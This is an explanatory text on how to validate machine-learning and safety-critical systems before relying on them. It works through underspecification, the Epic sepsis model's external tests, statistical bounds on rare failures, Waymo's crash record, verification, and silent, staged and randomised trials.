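Using the shortcut improved accuracy on the pooled X-rays, so any network trained on them would probably learn it. D'Amour's paper concerns a different failure, in which the data favor neither the right cue nor the wrong one. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

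Suppose a model scores an X-ray as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 if the X-ray shows a shadow on the lung and $x_2$ is 1 if it carries a mark from the scanner. If the shadow and the mark always occur together in the collected data, all weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ give identical scores on every training and test image. At a hospital whose scanner leaves no mark, a patient with a shadow gets a score of $w_1$, which might be 0.9 after one training run and 0.2 after another, depending on the random starting weights.

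D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect by training the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices. They checked that the runs scored alike on ordinary test data, then gave them the same stress tests. Fifty runs of a standard image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A run's accuracy on the original photographs gave little indication of how accurate it would be on the pixelated ones.

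The experiment was repeated with ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks' AUROCs varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two networks with almost the same calibration on the four familiar camera types had clearly different calibration on the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the larger variation in AUROC.

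The evidence is weaker for ten networks that classify skin conditions. Accuracy varied across runs by more than chance would readily explain in only one of the four skin types tested, and the researchers call that analysis exploratory. The effect was stronger in language models. Among 100 versions that scored similarly on a test of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, some relied far more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do.

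A validation result therefore applies only to one set of weights. If a supplier trains the same network again on the same data, the new version may match the old one's test score and still fail on a camera that the old one handled. Training many versions and keeping the one that does best on stress tests may not solve this, because in the ImageNet experiment, doing well on one kind of corruption did not reliably predict doing well on another. The selected version might do well only on the tests the team chose.

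### The Epic sepsis model at other hospitals

Few prediction models have had as many external tests as the Epic Sepsis Model, which the American medical-records company Epic Systems released in 2018. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The first version used a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and the second, from 2022, combines many decision trees. Neither is a deep network, but hospitals that buy a deep-learning system also need to know whether the developer's performance figures will hold for their own patients.

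By 2021, hundreds of US hospitals had installed the first version of Epic's sepsis prediction model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applied it to the records of 27,697 University of Michigan patients, covering 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic's documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The model alerted on 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics.

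The disagreement with Epic was partly about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically useful. The first version of Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so some of the model's apparent accuracy could come from the doctors' own judgement.

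The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish in patients who are already very ill.

Epic changed the inputs and the definition of sepsis for the second version, and let hospitals tune it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same patients in four health systems and found that the newer one did better at every site. The table compares these results with the other evaluations, using each patient's highest score and, for the second version, a standard clinical definition called Sepsis-3.

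| Evaluation | Version | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | First | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | First | 0.65 to 0.84 | 60% | 7% to 14% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Second, tuned locally | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second, not tuned | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Second, trained locally | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

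Despite the improvement, most alerts are still false, and a hospital cannot copy another's settings. To catch 60% of cases, one of the four systems needed to alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. The 60% figure also excludes patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using scores that early. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower sensitivity there to about 42%.

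How evaluators define the outcome and score the predictions can change the result as much as switching hospitals. When Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis, the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they checked the score at each hour of the stay against whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The hourly method gave about 24 false alerts for every true one. It is closer to what a nurse experiences, but its results depend on the length of the window the evaluator chooses.

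### The hospital alert at a second site

A change of site can lower positive predictive value in the same way as a fall in prevalence at one hospital. Suppose that a second hospital buys the invented alert, and that 2% of its patients develop the condition instead of 7%. Sensitivity is still 0.80 and specificity 0.90. Among 1,000 patients, the alert finds 16 of the 20 cases and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980:

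$$\text{PPV} = \frac{16}{16 + 98} \approx 0.14$$

Positive predictive value falls from about 38% at the first hospital to 14% at the second, where nurses see about six false alerts for each true one, compared with fewer than two at the first. The alert would still meet both numerical limits in the first hospital's claim, since it misses 20% of cases and raises 98 false alerts per 1,000 patients, just under the permitted 100. If a second hospital cares about the share of alerts that are true, it has to write its own claim.

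An alert multiplies the odds that a patient will develop the condition by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which here is 0.80 / 0.10 = 8. The odds rise from 7:93 to 56:93 at the first hospital and from 2:98 to 16:98 at the second. To match the first hospital's positive predictive value of 38% without losing sensitivity, the alert would need a specificity of about 97.3% at the second hospital.

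The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but the Boston results by age show that they can easily change. If the second hospital had older patients and specificity fell to 0.80, the system would produce 196 false alerts and its positive predictive value would be below 8%. A buyer who knows only the local prevalence can calculate the 14%, but needs local test results to find out whether the alert does worse.

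### Methods meant to make models transfer

Developers often respond to a failed external test by collecting more varied data. In Zech's study, the network trained at two hospitals had a higher AUROC in Indiana than either single-hospital network, though with so few cases this may be chance. The study also shows that adding hospitals with different disease rates can do harm, because the network can learn to recognize the hospital instead of the disease. Developers can reduce this risk by balancing the rates across sites, as the researchers did in their experiment, but this means leaving out data.

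Domain generalisation changes the training method. The developers record which site each example came from and discourage the network from using cues that work at some sites only. One version minimises the loss at the worst training site instead of the average loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_s L_s(\theta)$$

where $L_s$ is the average loss at site $s$. This can help only with differences that appear among the training sites. If all of them use the same brand of scanner, nothing discourages the network from relying on it.

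Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published WILDS in 2021 to test methods for handling distribution shift on realistic examples. Its ten datasets include tissue slides from different hospitals and wildlife photographs from different camera locations. On every dataset, a model trained in the standard way did substantially worse outside its training conditions than within them, and the existing methods did not close the gap.

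Developers can also start from a large model pretrained on a vast general dataset and adapt it to the task. D'Amour and colleagues tested one pretrained on about 300 million images. Its accuracy was 86.2% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 55.5% on heavily pixelated ones, a drop of about 31 points compared with 56 for the standard classifier. Pretraining at that scale therefore removed nearly half of the loss. Underspecification remained, with accuracy on low-contrast images having a standard deviation of 1.9 points across 30 runs whose scores on ordinary photographs were almost identical. The eye and skin networks had also started from pretrained networks, but much smaller ones.

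Those models date from 2020, and developers have since trained far larger ones. Measuring the gap is harder for a newer model trained on much of the public web, because its training data may already include the "new" test images. The sepsis evaluations of 2026 do not establish how large the gap is for such models, since they concern tree-based models without this kind of pretraining. They are more relevant to local adjustment.

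The simplest local adjustment is recalibration, which changes the predicted probabilities but leaves the ranking alone. If the second hospital differs from the first only in how common the condition is, it can multiply every patient's predicted odds by the ratio of the two hospitals' odds:

$$\frac{2/98}{7/93} \approx 0.27$$

After recalibration, a predicted risk of 20% becomes about 6%. If the hospital keeps the same risk threshold, fewer patients will trigger an alert and the alert will miss more true cases. Recalibration does not change the order in which the model ranks patients, so it cannot fix a model that ranks them by the wrong cue.

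Many buyers of Epic's second version retrain it on local records, which can change the ranking. Dutta and colleagues trained theirs on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023 and tested it on patients from 2024. How much such training helps is unclear. The untuned version's AUROC of 0.86 in Boston lies within the range for the tuned versions, but none of these studies compared tuned and untuned versions on the same patients. Local training also makes a good result at one hospital system weaker evidence about the next, because four systems that each tune the model end up with four different models.

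### From ten sites to the eleventh

Suppose the hospital alert passes at ten hospitals with its weights fixed. Whether it will pass at an eleventh depends on how that hospital differs from the first ten, and the ten results alone don't include that information.

Suppose an alert has been tested at ten hospitals and an eleventh buys it. If all eleven are a random sample from the same population of hospitals, each is equally likely to be the one where the alert does worst, so there is a 1 in 11 chance, about 9%, that it will do worse at the eleventh than at any of the ten tested. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 19 tested hospitals. Testing more patients at the original ten would not reduce it, and the calculation gives no limit on how much worse the alert could do at the eleventh. Test sites also aren't usually a random sample, because they need good records and staff who can run a study,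 and a small hospital that buys the alert may have neither.

Alternatively, the team can assume that hospitals differ only in features it can measure, such as age and prevalence, and use the local mix to calculate the expected performance. It then has to know which features matter. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department's scanners came from a different manufacturer than those on the wards, and the hospital's archive stored their images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues learned this only later, when they looked through the images by hand.

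The eleventh hospital can avoid both assumptions by testing the alert on its own patients. If 2% of them develop the condition, a test on 1,000 patients will include about 20 cases. If the alert finds 16 of these, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 58% and 92%.

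## Calculating how much evidence rare failures require

If a system gets through a long test without failing, either it is safe or the test was too short to catch a rare failure. A team can use statistics to calculate the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a test, but not to determine which explanation is correct.

### The bound for a test without failures

Suppose that a system fails on each case with probability $p$, and that the cases are independent, so a failure on one makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. The probability that the system gets through $n$ cases without failing is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean run of this length would happen only 5% of the time:

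$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Suppose the hospital worries that its alert sometimes attaches one patient's blood results to another. An auditor checks 299 randomly chosen records and finds no mix-up. The upper limit is $1 - 0.05^{1/299}$, or 0.997%, so the audit supports a rate below 1%. With 298 records, the limit would be just above 1%. One mix-up among the 299 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and the auditor would need to check 473 records in total, with no further mix-ups, to bring it back below 1%.

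The 95% means that if the true rate were 1% or more, at least 95% of such audits would find a mix-up. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand. If all 299 records came from one quiet week, the audit would probably miss a fault that occurs only when the laboratory is overloaded.

The number of cases needed grows as the tolerable error rate shrinks. To show that a disastrous error affects fewer than one patient in 100,000, the hospital would need about 300,000 patients without such an error. At 1,000 patients a week, that would take nearly six years.

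### How many miles show that a car is safe

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile is a trial, the number of miles without a death that would support a rate no higher than this is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a single death during that time would invalidate the result.

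It takes far more driving to show that the cars are better than people. If $\lambda_0$ is the human death rate and $\lambda_1$ the cars' true rate, the required mileage is

$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_0 - \lambda_1}\right)^2$$

The 1.645 limits the risk of declaring an improvement that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For cars that are 20% safer, $\lambda_1$ is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles and the required distance is about 11 billion miles. Without the 0.842 it is 5 billion, but a study of that size would have only an even chance of detecting the improvement. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so detecting a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles.

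Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths:

| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, after no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
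| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

These figures are optimistic because they depend on the human rate being exactly known and constant. The rate has fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, and could fall again while the cars are being tested. But fleets are now much larger than 100 cars. Waymo has about 4,000 and added 50 million driverless miles in the second quarter of 2026, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). At that pace, driving 11 billion miles would still take more than 50 years.

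### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers had met this problem decades earlier in software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. To support a claim of at most one failure per billion hours, a team needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one unit. In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement ten times as strict, at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A unit that just met it would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 units running in parallel, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

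Extrapolating from early bug fixes is unlikely to spare developers the wait. In this method, they fix each bug as testing reveals it, plot how the failure rate falls and extend the line. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and the last few would cause failures too rarely for testing to find them. Even for the program that improved fastest, finding the last bug would take about 45,000 years. Extrapolation is even less reliable for a neural network, because retraining can introduce new errors while it removes old ones.

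Redundancy seems more promising, but its benefit depends on whether failures are independent. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the system then fails about once in 100 million hours. If the failures are not independent, its chance of failing in a given hour could be as high as about 1%.

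Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that failures are independent by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Even a better result would not have shown that very reliable systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli pointed out that if joint failures occurred once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would most likely reveal none. Separate networks trained on the same data can fail together because they can all learn the same shortcut, such as the hospital-specific clues in Zech's X-rays.

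Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian statistics, which combines prior beliefs with new data. For an assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for $t$ hours without failing will survive another $s$ hours with probability

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. That chance is as high as 95% only for the next 53 hours. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood therefore describes the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

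For some systems, the required testing is feasible. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day in use, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. A hospital could quickly run its network on a million stored records, but they would have to come from different patients with known outcomes. Running the same few thousand records again would add no evidence.

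### What Waymo's crash record can settle

Robotaxis now provide the most evidence about a deep-learning system in dangerous use. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers using data from the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human at the wheel up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. That is about 38 times the 7.14 million miles in its early study.

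The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It covers passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Because crash rates vary within a city, Waymo weights the benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. For crashes with any injury, Waymo assumes that 32% are never reported to the police and raises the human rate to account for them.

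| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The crash counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation on those counts. The calculation assumes that the human rate is known exactly, so the intervals allow for chance in the crash counts but not for a badly chosen benchmark.

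Neither chance nor the reporting correction explains the gap in crashes with injuries or airbag deployments. Without the correction, about 696 injury crashes would be expected instead of 1,024, and the reduction would still be about 74%. The evidence on serious injuries is also strong for the five areas combined, but weak for some of them individually. In Atlanta, for example, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes, but fewer than two were expected.

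The evidence on deaths is still inconclusive. Waymo's table combines them with serious injuries, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company does not yet have enough miles to separate the two. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271.3 million miles would bring about three deaths. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that the cars' death rate is no higher. The miles also span several years of software, and it is debatable how many of them count as evidence for the current version.

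Waymo carried out the comparison itself. It has published the methods in peer-reviewed journals and offers the data for download, so outsiders can repeat the calculations, but they still rely on the company's mileage figures. Lin and colleagues do not consider such work invalid, since few others could do it, but they ask for independent replication where feasible.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, partly replicated Waymo's results using federal crash data, excluding the milder crashes. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS reports that the cars had 68% fewer of the remaining crashes per mile than human drivers. Smart Cities Dive gave the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The study covers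 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, and its mileage data also came from Waymo.

The results for individual cities agree less. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they count different crashes, cover different years and build their benchmarks differently. But the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size.

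Critics also question using the average human driver as the benchmark. That average includes drunk and distracted people and old cars, and some critics cited by Infobae think the comparison mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo tested part of this objection using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars still had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving the latest models. Nobody has a good estimate of how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for them. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that summary figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures and traffic jams.

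### Counting milder events

If deaths are too rare to count, a team can count a more common event. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, proposed using crashes. Seat belts and airbags stop most crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will still have them. By his reading of the RAND graph, 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each would be enough. Thomas (2016) replied that this holds only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.

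The method also assumes that crashes of driverless cars are as likely to be fatal as crashes of human-driven ones. If driverless cars crashed half as often, but each crash was three times as likely to be fatal, they would look twice as safe while causing 50% more deaths.

Waymo's figures suggest that the proportion does change. At human rates, about one injury crash in 18 would be serious or fatal, whereas for Waymo it was one in 61, though three serious crashes are too few for a precise ratio. Without the reporting correction, the human figure would be one in 12 and the difference would be larger. Comparing only milder events therefore understates the advantage of Waymo's cars. Another company's cars might have a higher proportion of serious crashes than human drivers do, and only counting those crashes would reveal it.

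### Simulating dangerous cases more often

On real roads, most miles are uneventful. A simulator can stage dangerous situations far more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If a situation $x$ has probability $P(x)$ on the road and $Q(x)$ in the simulator, each simulated crash counts as

$$w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

crashes instead of one.

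Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once in a million miles on the road, and the simulator makes this happen every 100 miles. Each simulated crash then has a weight of 1/10,000. If the tested car crashes 20 times in a million simulated miles, its estimated rate for this type of crash is two per billion miles. On real roads, it would take about 10 billion miles to see 20 such crashes.

In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the simulated traffic around a car to behave dangerously at the moments that mattered most. They reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic.

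The saving depends on knowing $P(x)$. If dangerous cut-ins happen five times as often as the team thought, the true rate of crashes from them is five times the estimate. The car also has to react in the simulator as it would on the road, which is hard to guarantee for a network that reads camera images. A situation that nobody put in the simulator contributes nothing to the estimate, even if it could kill many people. Road data can help check both $P(x)$ and the car's simulated reactions, by comparing how often common situations occur and how the car handles them, but they are much less help in finding situations missing from the simulator.

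### Giving credit for earlier evidence

A team usually starts with some opinion about its system, which may be based on simulation results, a good record with an earlier version or a careful design. Bayesian statistics lets the team count this prior evidence, which can greatly reduce the amount of testing still needed. The size of the reduction depends on how much weight the team gives that evidence.

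Suppose a car is known to be either ten times safer than human drivers or exactly as dangerous. Assessors who start out 50% sure that it is safer need about 300 million miles without a death to become 95% sure. If earlier evidence has already made them 90% sure, they need about 76 million. That reduction of 224 million miles depends on their confidence in the earlier evidence being justified.

This is reasonable if the evidence justifies the confidence. But a group that built the car may consider 90% modest, while an outsider might not go above 60%. An overconfident group will eventually learn of its mistake from test miles, but in this example only through deaths. The outsider can at least ask which results support the 90% and repeat the calculation with a lower figure.

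### Proving properties of a network

A proof covers every input in a defined set, including inputs no tester would try. Verification programs use the fact that a common type of unit in a neural network either passes on its sum or outputs zero. Once the program fixes which units pass on their sums and which output zero, the network becomes a linear formula that the program can check exactly. With 300 units there are up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, so the program has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

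Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) did this in *Reluplex* for networks from an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. The system used 45 networks with 300 such units each. Each network had five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. Because these quantities have a physical meaning, engineers could write rules about them, such as that a network advises no manoeuvre when the other aircraft is far away. The program proved that particular networks followed several of these rules, and it found an input that broke another rule.

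Nobody can write such a rule for pedestrians in terms of pixels, so for image networks researchers usually prove only that no small change to a particular image alters the answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved this for networks with millions of weights by classifying many noisy copies of an image and taking the most common answer. The wider the margin of the vote, the larger the change the answer can withstand. Because the copies are random, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

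For 49% of ImageNet test images, the classifier in "Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" gave the right answer and was guaranteed to keep giving it under any change with a total size (the square root of the summed squares) below 0.5. Spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, a change of 0.5 is about a third of one brightness step per value, which is far less than the change caused by rain on the lens.

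Such a proof also does not establish whether the original answer was right, or what share of future images will have the same protection. A team can estimate that share only from a sample, so the bounds for counting failures apply here too.

### Adding a simpler independent checker

Engineers can put a second, much simpler device beside the network to override dangerous outputs, instead of proving things about the network itself. In a car, this might be a radar that triggers the brakes whenever something solid is within stopping distance. If the device is simple enough, engineers may be able to verify it completely.

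Butler and Finelli's objection to redundant programs seems to apply here too, because the network and the checker might fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a way around it in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*. They ask how likely it is that the checker contains any fault at all, instead of how often it fails. A faultless checker never fails, whatever the network does, so

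$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(\text{network fails}) \times P(\text{checker has a fault})$$

Suppose the network fails in one dangerous situation in 10,000, and engineers estimate a one-in-1,000 chance that the checker has any fault. Both would then fail at the same time in at most one situation in 10 million. Testers would need about 30 million situations without a failure to support that figure directly, but only about 30,000 to support the figure for the network.

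The one in 1,000 figure is a judgement about a proof and the people who checked it, and no amount of driving can measure it precisely. The claim that the checker is faultless must also cover its requirements and its sensor. If the radar fails to detect a pedestrian beside a parked lorry, the checker will not brake, even if its software is perfect. Engineers could add a camera and a program that recognises people, but that program would probably be another deep network. The checker can also brake when there is no danger, and a driver behind may not stop in time.

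## Trying the system in its workplace before relying on it

A hospital that has tested its alert on stored records still does not know whether live data will reach the alert in time, or what nurses will do when it goes off. It can find out in steps that give the alert increasing influence over patients' care. In a silent trial, the alert runs but nobody acts on it. In a staged release, a few wards act on it before the rest do. In a randomised trial, the hospital chooses at random who gets the alert, so it can measure the alert's effect.

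### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the hospital connects the alert to its laboratory system and computes every patient's risk as blood results arrive, but hides the scores from nurses. After 48 hours, the team checks which patients developed the condition and compares this with the scores. Engineers who test cars call the same procedure shadow mode, in which the software computes when it would brake or steer while a person drives.

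A silent trial tests whether the system does as well on live data as on stored data. Suppose the hospital's records give each blood result the time when the nurse drew the blood, but the laboratory takes three hours to send it. On stored records, the alert would seem to warn three hours earlier than it can in use. A silent trial would expose this delay, as well as a ward that sends no data or a laboratory that has switched to different units. Because no nurse sees the alerts during the trial, they cannot change the outcomes the team uses to score them.

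The team should decide beforehand which results would stop it from going further. It might require that 99% of patients get a score within ten minutes of their blood result, and that the 95% interval for sensitivity lie above the 75% in the hospital's claim. In an average week the alert finds 56 of 70 cases, so after one week its true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 69% and 88%. After six weeks at that rate, it would have found 336 of 420 cases, and the interval would run from about 76% to 84%, just high enough to pass. The team also needs a rule for warnings that look urgent. It could keep the scores unopened until the outcomes are known, so that no researcher has to choose between spoiling the trial and withholding a warning.

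Teams are wrong to treat a good silent trial as evidence that the alert helps patients. Suppose nurses respond to only 60% of true alerts because most alerts are false. The alert would then lead to action in about 34 of the week's 70 cases, although its measured sensitivity would still be 80%. A paper checklist that found 42 cases would do better. Shadow mode for driving software has the same limitation. If the software would have braked and the driver did not, no one can tell from the log whether the car behind would have stopped.

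### Staged release

In a staged release, a small share of users gets the system first, and the team widens use only if set limits hold. This shows whether anything goes wrong once people rely on the system, while few of them are exposed to it. The hospital might start with one ward of 50 patients a week, extend the alert to five such wards after four weeks and to the whole hospital after eight. Suppose that a fault sends the alert to the wrong bedside for one patient in 1,000:

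| Stage | Patients in four weeks | Chance of at least one such error |
|---|---|---|
| One ward | 200 | 18% |
| Five wards | 1,000 | 63% |
| Whole hospital | 4,000 | 98% |

In a release limited to a single ward, the team would most likely miss a fault that affects one patient a week at full release. Small stages reveal common problems well, such as alerts that nobody answers. For rare and serious problems, the team can decide to stop the release after a single event.

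Limits on common events have to allow for chance. If the team checks false alerts weekly, with a limit that a sound system would exceed in 5% of weeks, the probability of at least one needless stop in 26 weeks is

$$1 - 0.95^{26} \approx 0.74$$

To keep the overall chance of a false alarm near 5%, the team would need a limit that a sound system exceeds in only about 0.2% of weeks. But a limit that loose would make the team slower to notice a real deterioration.

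A staged release can also make the system look better than it is, because the first wards are often volunteers, whose staff may be keener on the alert than their colleagues. There is no fair comparison either, so a fall in deaths after an April launch may be due to the end of winter.

### Randomised trials

Random assignment deals with both problems because the groups with and without the system are alike on average in every other respect, including season. The team can then test whether using the system changes what happens to patients. Before the trial, the team has to decide on the main outcome, the number of patients and the result that would count as success.

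Suppose 14 in 1,000 of the hospital's patients die under normal care ($p_0 = 0.014$), and the hospital hopes that the alert will prevent a quarter of these deaths ($p_1 = 0.0105$). Each group then needs

$$n = (1.96 + 0.842)^2\,\frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_0 - p_1)^2} \approx 15{,}500$$

patients. As in the mileage calculations for cars, the constants allow a 5% risk of a false finding and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. At 1,000 patients a week, the trial would take 31 weeks, compared with six for the silent trial. If the alert prevented only 15% of the deaths, it would take 91 weeks.

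The team will want to compare deaths between the groups before the trial ends, in case the alert does harm. Each extra comparison makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance, so the threshold for stopping early has to be stricter than the one used at the end. Many trials enroll too few patients, or measure accuracy instead of deaths because that takes fewer patients, and then cannot show whether anyone benefited.

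### Google's eye-screening system in Thai clinics

Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can lead to blindness. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away, and an answer could take ten weeks. Google's deep network detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle answer within ten minutes.

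Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at 11 clinics. The network rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Under the study's rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses lost time trying to retake or edit photographs. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reported that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, and one nurse complained of screening only ten patients in two hours.

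An accuracy figure that covers only gradable images leaves all of this out. If a network correctly classifies 90% of the images it accepts but rejects a fifth of the photographs nurses take, it gives a correct answer for 72% of those photographs. A silent trial could have revealed the rejections and slow uploads, because both appear in a log, but not that patients would lose a day's work to an unnecessary referral.

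Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the researchers changed the procedure during the study so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone made a referral. She also reports that nurses could identify a positive result on the spot and refer the patient sooner.

Later results on accuracy were good. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The network gave its recommendations immediately, and retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. For sight-threatening disease, the network's sensitivity was 91.4% and the specialists' was 84.8%, a difference not easily explained by chance. Specificity was 95.4% for the network and 95.5% for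 the specialists.

This is strong evidence that the network can read photographs from ordinary clinics as well as specialists do. It is much weaker evidence about the network's effect on care, because the study had no group without the network and left out patients whose eyes nobody could photograph. One open question raised in *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, is whether patients are more likely to attend a referral when they get it on the spot. Google has since licensed the model to partners in Thailand and India. According to MobiHealthNews' *Google licenses AI diabetic retinopathy model to partners in India, Thailand*, the partners aim to provide six million free screenings over a decade.

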